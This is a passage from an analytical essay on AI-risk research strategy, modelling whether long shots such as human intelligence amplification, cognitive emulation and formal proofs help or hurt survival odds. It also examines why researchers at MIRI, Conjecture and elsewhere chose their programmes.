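Alignment needs difficult ideas too, but Benson-Tilsen lists reasons why it might gain less from the extra brainpower. AI developers can run many experiments at once and combine the results. Progress in alignment often means learning that a whole class of solutions won't work, which everyone has to absorb before going further. He thinks alignment also depends more on patience, humility and judgement, which intelligence tests measure poorly. Moderately gifted people can contribute to AI development, while alignment may benefit mainly from the very few who are exceptionally gifted. Selection would probably produce many more moderately gifted people than exceptionally gifted ones.

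Even speeding up alignment and dangerous AI equally could be bad. If alignment needs another 40 years of work and dangerous AI needs 20, doubling the pace of both leaves alignment ten years late instead of 20, and everyone dies a decade sooner. Smarter people help only if a constraint they can't overcome, such as a treaty or a shortage of chips, holds back dangerous AI in the meantime.

This affects the earlier calculation, in which a 5% yearly chance of superhuman AI gave humanity a 7.7% chance of lasting until year 50 and a 12.9% chance of reaching year 40. Suppose some other solution would make the world safe in year 50, and HIA would do so in year 40. If the first enhanced adults start work in year 30 and double the yearly chance of superhuman AI to 10% until they succeed, the chance of survival with HIA is 0.95³⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or 7.5%. That is slightly lower than the 7.7% chance without HIA,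 even though the programme worked as planned.

Benson-Tilsen assumes that HIA would be open to everyone, since restricting it to people of good character would be unfair and impractical. He compares a society that becomes more capable but no wiser to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. A reader added that millions of very intelligent people are alive today and nearly all of them have heard about AI, but almost none are trying to make it safe. In the reader's view, intelligence does little to help people see what matters most.

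The objection that enhanced children might grow up to develop AI is the most troubling, because many clever people already do. Many of those people had settled careers before the danger was widely known, and children who grow up hearing about it might choose differently. But Benson-Tilsen himself notes that people are still moving into AI development despite the warnings, and that the money on offer would attract enhanced children too.

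### One more company in the race

One critic of cognitive emulation (CoEm) thought Conjecture was presenting itself as the good people with the good AI, as OpenAI and others had before. Outsiders would have to trust that the system was safe, because a CoEm locked in a secure building looks the same as any other secret AI. Its existence could also encourage rivals to copy the design, and they would have no particular reason to keep its limits.

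A new rival matters because companies may launch dangerous systems sooner when they fear that someone else will. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race and finds a "suicide region," in which rational competitors deploy a technology early even though its expected value is negative. Suppose two companies each have a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone. If one expects the other to launch, it faces the same 30% risk whether it launches or waits, so its choice depends only on profit, and waiting would mean losing the market.

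In the model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy against society's interest. Lesser disasters, such as a financial crash caused by a trading program, would not stop them either. The model suggests that a company is unlikely to calm the race by joining it, though a binding agreement would change the conditions that produce this result.

Conjecture hoped to offer the benefits of CoEm in exchange for promises not to build general AI, but the project ended before anyone could find out whether that would work. Keeping the technical details secret probably limited the harm.

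### False assurance and diverted effort

Any safety programme can do harm by persuading people that a dangerous system is safe. For example, a proof may hold only for an incomplete description of the world, and an emulated person may pass an interview but change later.

Pessimists have more reason than optimists to worry about flawed safety checks. A government might refuse to allow the release of a powerful AI until it passes a check that every safe system and 20% of unsafe ones would pass. If 90% of submitted systems are unsafe, then out of every 100, 10 safe ones and 18 unsafe ones will pass, so a certified system is still 64% likely to be unsafe. If only 10% were unsafe, the figure would be about 2%. A check that is quite useful when most systems are safe could therefore be disastrous when most are unsafe, at least if the government would otherwise have kept waiting.

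A long shot can also do less dramatic harm by diverting effort from better work. The break-even rule compares a bet with doing nothing, but the people who work on a long shot would usually have done something else. A programme that adds 0.08 percentage points to the chance of survival easily passes the rule, but it leaves humanity worse off if it takes its staff from work that would have added 0.1. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the April 2026 analysis with the low estimate for emulation funding, also doubts that emulated people would reveal much about human values that researchers couldn't learn more cheaply from living people and language models. One reader of the analysis concluded that emulation is "a bad investment of time or money."

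Alignment research can also make AI more capable. The critic of brain emulation says that public alignment research has already had this effect, without showing how to align AI. If so, incremental empirical work can do harm too, and it should have to pass the same rule as long shots.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

The threshold model treats all failures as equally bad, which is wrong if some of them are worse than everybody dying.

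In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) defines a hyperexistential catastrophe as an outcome worse than one in which an AI quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. He proposes that designers of advanced AI stay well away from any design that could produce such an outcome. His example is an AI that contains an exact statement of human values, built by people who aren't certain they can make the AI pursue those values. An AI that has no information about human values might kill everyone as a side effect, but one that has the full statement and uses it incorrectly could do something much worse.

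On his site Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls cases like this near misses, meaning that alignment is mostly right but slightly wrong. Some near misses could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. He describes a "Laffer-type curve" for alignment research, after the economists' curve on which tax revenue first rises and then falls as tax rates go up. The risk of enormous suffering would rise as researchers approached success and fall only once they were very close.

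In the earlier example, survival required a level of 3. Suppose results between 2.5 and 3 are near misses of this kind. The incremental programme, with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, lands there 0.13% of the time and almost never succeeds. The long shot, with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1, lands there 1.65% of the time and succeeds 0.6% of the time. Choosing the long shot therefore adds about 0.6 percentage points of success and 1.5 percentage points of near misses. Anyone who thinks a near miss is more than about two fifths as far below extinction as survival is above it should choose the incremental programme.

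Emulation and reprogenetics could also go wrong in this way without any technical error. One reader of the argument against emulation pointed out that a few greatly enhanced copies would have power over everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that even an AI aligned with people's present values could lock in their moral failings. A copy of a present-day person would have the same failings.

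How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such outcomes are, and people disagree about that. In the discussion *How likely are s-risks* (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), one participant judged them much less likely than either extinction or success. Sceptics of near misses say a typical failure would leave no people in the universe. Others think alignment could narrowly fail in many more ways than it could succeed, leaving people alive but without something essential. Nobody has good evidence about how likely these near misses are. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* favours narrow projects, including research on avoiding near misses, over broad efforts that change many things at once and could backfire. Brain emulation and human enhancement are both very broad efforts.

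### Many gambles at once

A start-up that splits its money across ten independent bets usually faces less risk than one that stakes everything on a single bet, because gains on some bets offset losses on others. This doesn't work if any one loss could be impossible to recover from.

Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of survival, and each gamble has a 10% chance of finding a solution that would save a doomed world. Each gamble also has a 20% chance of killing everyone, whatever the others achieve. If N groups gamble independently at the same time, the chance of survival is

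0.8ᴺ × (0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ)).

| Number of gambles | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 14.6% |
| 4 | 14.6% |
| 10 | 7.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% |

For people in this position, the first gamble is an excellent idea, but the fifth is a mistake, and taking 20 halves humanity's original chance of survival. Yet each group, if it considered only its own project, would expect it to multiply that chance almost fivefold.

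If the groups took turns and stopped as soon as one succeeded, ten gambles would give about a 28% chance of survival, four times the chance if all ten were taken at once. The groups would need to agree on an order, recognise a success and have enough time, but a race gives them no reason to arrange this.

Few of the research programmes that pessimists favour are gambles of this sort early on. An AI company that launches a superhuman system with a few safety measures it hopes will work is much closer to the example, and several companies may do so within months of each other. Spreading money across many long shots still makes sense for the field when a failure would lose only the money, but if a failure could kill everyone, the groups need to agree beforehand on how many of them will try.

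## Do pessimists choose by expected value or by expertise and taste?

Pessimists who roughly agree about the danger still choose very different work. In January 2024 MIRI called it very unlikely that alignment research would move fast enough to prevent extinction, and announced that it was prioritizing policy and communication. A month later Leahy wrote that nobody had a solution to alignment, and that his company was committed to cognitive emulation (CoEm). Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is too hard for anyone alive today, and works on reprogenetics. If they were all calculating expected value from the same evidence, their choices should have been more similar.

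Many of them also chose something close to what they already knew. Leahy had helped build open-source language models before he founded a company to make safer software out of them. Tegmark is a physicist and Dalrymple has a mathematical background, and both want proofs. They may be sensibly using their skills, or they may have chosen work they like and found the arguments for it afterwards.

### Three explanations

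The simplest explanation is that pessimists choose by expected value alone, estimating how much each programme would add to the chance of survival and joining the one with the highest estimate, whatever their training.

Comparative advantage brings skill into the calculation. Let v be what an average worker adds to a programme, and a the number of average workers that a particular person is worth there. She should join the programme with the largest

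v × a.

Suppose a mathematician can do the work of three average people in writing proofs but only one in genetics. Even if the average geneticist does twice as much good as the average proof-writer, the mathematician should still write proofs, because 1 × 3 is more than 2 × 1. She should switch only if the average geneticist does more than three times as much good.

Economists use the term "comparative advantage" more narrowly, for how a group should divide its jobs. Suppose Ana would add 6 units in policy or 5 in research, and Ben would add 3 in policy or 1 in research. If the group needs one person in each job, Ana should do the research, because the total is then 8 instead of 7. This is true even though she is better at policy than at research, and better than Ben at both.

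People usually know their own skills better than they know a long shot's odds, which strengthens the case for sticking with work they are good at. If rough estimates deserve only half weight on a logarithmic scale, a programme that looks ten times better should count as about 3.2 times better, which barely outweighs the mathematician's threefold advantage at proofs.

Retraining also takes time. If someone expects five more useful years and needs three of them to learn a new field, a year of work there must be 2.5 times as valuable as a year in their current field for the switch to break even. If they expect 20 useful years, it need only be about 1.2 times as valuable. People who expect superhuman AI soon therefore have more reason to stay in their current field.

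The remaining explanation is that people choose by taste. They back work they enjoy, or that their friends respect, and then accept arguments for it more readily than arguments against it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The table shows the behaviour we would expect under each explanation.

| | Switching | Other people's programmes | Bad news about their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value alone | They move whenever something else looks better | They want everyone to join the best one | They lower their estimate and may leave |
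| Comparative advantage | They move if the gain outweighs the skills they lose | They may rate another programme higher and still stay | They leave more slowly, usually for work that uses similar skills |
| Taste | They seldom move, or move because their interests change | They find serious flaws in most of them | They explain it away |

### From logic to genetics

Benson-Tilsen moved far from his training. Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* describes him as a mathematics graduate, on leave from a doctorate in logic, who joined MIRI in June 2017 to work on the foundations of rational agency and other alignment questions. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that after seven years he concluded he wasn't smart enough to solve the problem, and that he doesn't think anyone else is either.

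The move also cost him money. In *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, a request for donations on Manifund, he reported that he had raised nothing and was living on his "meager personal savings." In his *FAQ* he regrets not having started on human intelligence amplification (HIA) a decade ago. Someone who simply preferred the work he was trained for would not have made the move.

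He is also fairly generous to rival programmes. He says halting AI development is a top priority, and he accepts that brain emulation would work, though he thinks it would take longer than reprogenetics and be very dangerous. He has offered to leave reprogenetics for a Manhattan-Project-scale effort to enhance adults, as someone choosing by expected value would, but he gives up little by offering while no such project exists. Naming a smaller project that would also persuade him to move would be better evidence.

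Taste may still have shaped his view of the problem. A theorist who has been stuck on a conceptual puzzle for seven years might conclude that the world is short of brainpower, while someone who had spent those years failing to get a law passed might blame a lack of political will. Benson-Tilsen's doubts about short timelines also fit his new work suspiciously well, since reprogenetics needs so much time. But those doubts would also have made it reasonable for him to spend years learning a new field, and an outsider can't tell whether the doubts or the choice of field came first.

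He also still uses some of his earlier skills. He and his colleagues organise an annual summit for researchers and publish reports on chromosome selection, which involves a lot of probability. Comparative advantage explains this part of his career better than you would expect from his degrees.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI has changed direction several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. It later spent several years building communities concerned with human extinction, then worked on alignment theory from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer research had "largely failed."

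MIRI then scaled back its alignment research and looked for other plans, before turning to policy and communication in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development. Yudkowsky's article in TIME had been received better than expected, and at a Senate forum the majority leader had asked everyone present for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

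This is a comparison of odds, and at least one staff member thought it neglected comparative advantage. In a footnote to the announcement, Lisa Thiergart argued that MIRI had a greater advantage in research over the medium to long term, and that it should hire more empirical researchers. Over the next one to three years, she also expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation.

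MIRI could answer that it was also good at communication. In late 2024 it pointed to its "track record of getting these ideas out into the world." Any organisation with such a varied history can find a past success to support its next plan, so comparative advantage is a weak explanation when applied only afterwards.

The change was a financial risk, and MIRI admitted that it didn't know how many of its old funders would pay for the new work. In its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI (2025) aimed for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million, though it secured all the matching funds on offer. By then it had a governance team and about seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, but it supported only a little technical alignment research. Its updates from autumn 2026 are still mostly about policy and public debate, including a memo on China's willingness to negotiate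 and a new channel for AI news.

Soares and Yudkowsky's own choice is harder to explain by taste alone. Both want humans to become smarter before anyone attempts technical alignment, yet neither works on uploading or genetics. Comparative advantage would explain this gap. So would expected value if enhancement can't arrive in time without a halt, since the halt then has to come first. But Yudkowsky has written for the public for decades, and he may just prefer it.

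### Conjecture and Safeguarded AI

Conjecture's founding announcement (2022) listed three directions: new ways of thinking about language models, interpretability that would work on very large models, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a group that had built open-source language models.

Seven months later, Conjecture (2022) judged that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its interpretability team had proposed a new basic unit for understanding neural networks, but the company called the proposal's practical value "negligible." It also said it had spent months too long on some projects. Conjecture published these criticisms of its own work, which motivated reasoners seldom do.

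By February 2023 Conjecture had made CoEm its main safety proposal. The change was quick, but not large for people who knew language models. Comparative advantage fits this change better than expected value alone, which gives no reason to expect the new programme to need the same skills as the old one.

The company's attitude to bad news then seems to have changed. In *Conjecture*, Leahy (2024) announced that after many months of dead ends the company was "all in on CoEm" and had never been so certain of a path forward. Conjecture had published no experimental results for CoEm that could support this certainty. Leahy may have had good private evidence, but outsiders could reasonably suspect that he was more committed than the evidence justified.

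Money is another possible explanation. Leahy described CoEm as "the AI businesses actually want to buy," and the company was already working with its first large customers. In 2022 it had admitted spending several months making its research easier for funders to follow, which slowed the research. Leahy could have had good reasons to believe in CoEm and still found it easier to continue because someone would pay for it.

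He eventually stopped. He now lobbies for a ban on superintelligence at ControlAI, a job that uses few of an engineer's skills. When Conjecture started, it doubted that getting people to coordinate was practical at all, but it changed its mind within months because other laboratories were more willing to cooperate than it had expected. His move to lobbying therefore had a long history, and it fits choosing by expected value reasonably well.

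Dalrymple's case is less useful. His mathematical background preceded Safeguarded AI, so his choice fits comparative advantage and taste equally well. But he had once worked on emulating the brain of the worm C. elegans, so proofs were not the only long shot he tried, and he later dropped much of his own design for Safeguarded AI. He also was not almost certain that alignment would fail, even before he became more hopeful.

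### How much four cases can show

These cases rule out the crudest version of the taste explanation, that people never leave a favourite programme, but they don't show how common such moves are. People who change direction are more likely to write essays about it than people who stay. If 10 of 200 pessimistic researchers switched fields and published their reasons, while the other 190 stayed and wrote nothing, someone reading the published explanations would find ten people who switched because of an argument, and might never notice that 95% had stayed.

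The cases aren't independent, either. Benson-Tilsen worked at MIRI, and he, Yudkowsky and Soares all concluded that humans need to become smarter before they can solve alignment. If one persuasive person convinced several others, their agreement shouldn't count as several pieces of evidence.

Written reasons can also be incomplete. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a staff member said the organisation wanted the freedom to try various "weird things," each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. That is a reasonable way to run a small organisation, but it gives outsiders little reasoning to check.

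Researchers who aren't pessimists also choose work by comparative advantage. When the interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed direction, it said it would choose problems partly on that basis. If optimistic and pessimistic researchers stay equally close to their training, pessimism can't explain why they do.

We would learn more from a good survey of what alignment researchers did before, which programmes they seriously considered and what would make them leave than from further anecdotes. In MIRI's autumn 2023 poll of its own researchers, the median forecast was nine years until AI reaches human level, and one person forecast 52. But we can't tell from a forecast why somebody chose one project over another.

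### When a field benefits from stubborn people

Even if taste explains many choices, the field might gain from it. In his 1990 paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better when its members don't all back the approach most likely to succeed.

Suppose ten researchers can each work on approach A, which has at most a 6% chance of solving a problem, or approach B, which has at most a 3% chance. An approach with n people working on it has 1 − 0.6ⁿ of its maximum chance, so each extra person helps less than the one before. Only one of the approaches can be right, so the total chance of solving the problem is the sum of their chances.

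| People on A | People on B | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.96% |
| 9 | 1 | 7.14% |
| 7 | 3 | 8.18% |
| 6 | 4 | 8.33% |
| 5 | 5 | 8.30% |

If all ten people choose the approach that is more likely to work, they will all choose A and miss more than a quarter of the chance of success they could have had. The tenth person on A adds only 0.024 percentage points to that chance, while the first person on B would add 1.2, about 50 times as much. This is why Benson-Tilsen prefers being the third person in a field to being the 3,000th.

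Kitcher argued that less noble motives can produce the better result. Suppose the researchers care only about credit, which is shared equally among those who chose the successful approach. With all ten on A, each can expect about 0.6% of the credit, while the first to switch to B can expect 1.2%. Researchers keep switching until seven are on A and three are on B, when nobody gains by moving. The chance of success is then 8.18%, very close to the best possible.

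Taste can also divide researchers well between approaches, provided that tastes differ. Four people who love approach B will work on it whether or not it is the better bet, and they don't need to know what the other six are doing. They will also be slow to leave. Suppose new evidence cuts B's maximum chance from 3% to 0.3%, so that the best split becomes eight to two. If the four refuse to move, the field's chance of success is only about 0.1 percentage points lower than it would be with the best split. If nobody had liked B, the field would have lost 2.4 percentage points while B still looked promising. In this example, the field loses much less when people stay with B too long than when nobody works on it, although that would change if work on B were dangerous instead of merely useless.

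Gaps appear when people have similar training and so find the same things interesting. Most people enter alignment through mathematics or computing, which may help explain why HIA has so few advocates there. One critic of MIRI's change of strategy guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The critic pointed out that late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because nearly all of them believed in absolute rest. In the critic's view, MIRI treated the failure of a few similar people as evidence that everyone would fail.

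Variety is hard to create on purpose. In 2022 Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator to help independent researchers develop radically different approaches to alignment. Its five participants learned a lot about the problem, but Conjecture concluded that the programme had not produced the new approaches it wanted, and did not plan to run it again. Conjecture then narrowed its own work to a single agenda because it was short of money, though it still believed that the field needed many bets. That choice can be reasonable if other organisations pursue different approaches.

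To divide the work, people need to know what others are covering. In Kitcher's model, researchers can see how many people work on each approach. Benson-Tilsen says nobody has written down how money and people are actually distributed, so donors who correctly think one area is the most important all give to it without noticing that another has almost nothing. A public list of who works on what would take little effort to make, and would let people with no strong preference choose neglected areas.

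### A test with the names removed

One way to separate the explanations is to have each group rate every programme before learning who backs it. An organiser would write one-page descriptions of the four long shots and an incremental project, giving all five the same budget. Raters would estimate each project's chance of success and how much success would help, then say which project they would fund and which they would join.

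If expected value alone explains people's choices, their ratings of the projects should not depend on their training, and they should want to join the project they rate highest. If comparative advantage also matters, the ratings should still not depend on training, but people might join a project that suits their skills better. A mathematician, for example, might fund reprogenetics but join the proof project. If taste influences people's choices, their ratings should depend on their training, with mathematicians giving better odds to proofs and neuroscientists to emulation.

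The sample need not be large. Suppose 20 people from each of four fields rate four long-shot programmes, one close to each field's work, and individual estimates vary by a factor of ten. If people rate their own field's programme twice as highly as outsiders do, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, just enough to detect.

Nearly all experienced researchers would recognise the programmes even with the names removed. A high rating from a supporter is also hard to interpret, since supporters may have joined because they already thought well of the programme, or may know something outsiders don't. It would be better to question people who are about to enter the field and then see what they choose.

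The organiser could test their response to bad news in the same way. Before the results of a worm emulation or a trial of polygenic scores come in, each person would write down how much a failure should lower their estimate. Anyone who barely changed their estimate after a failure would have to explain why to people who had seen their original answer.
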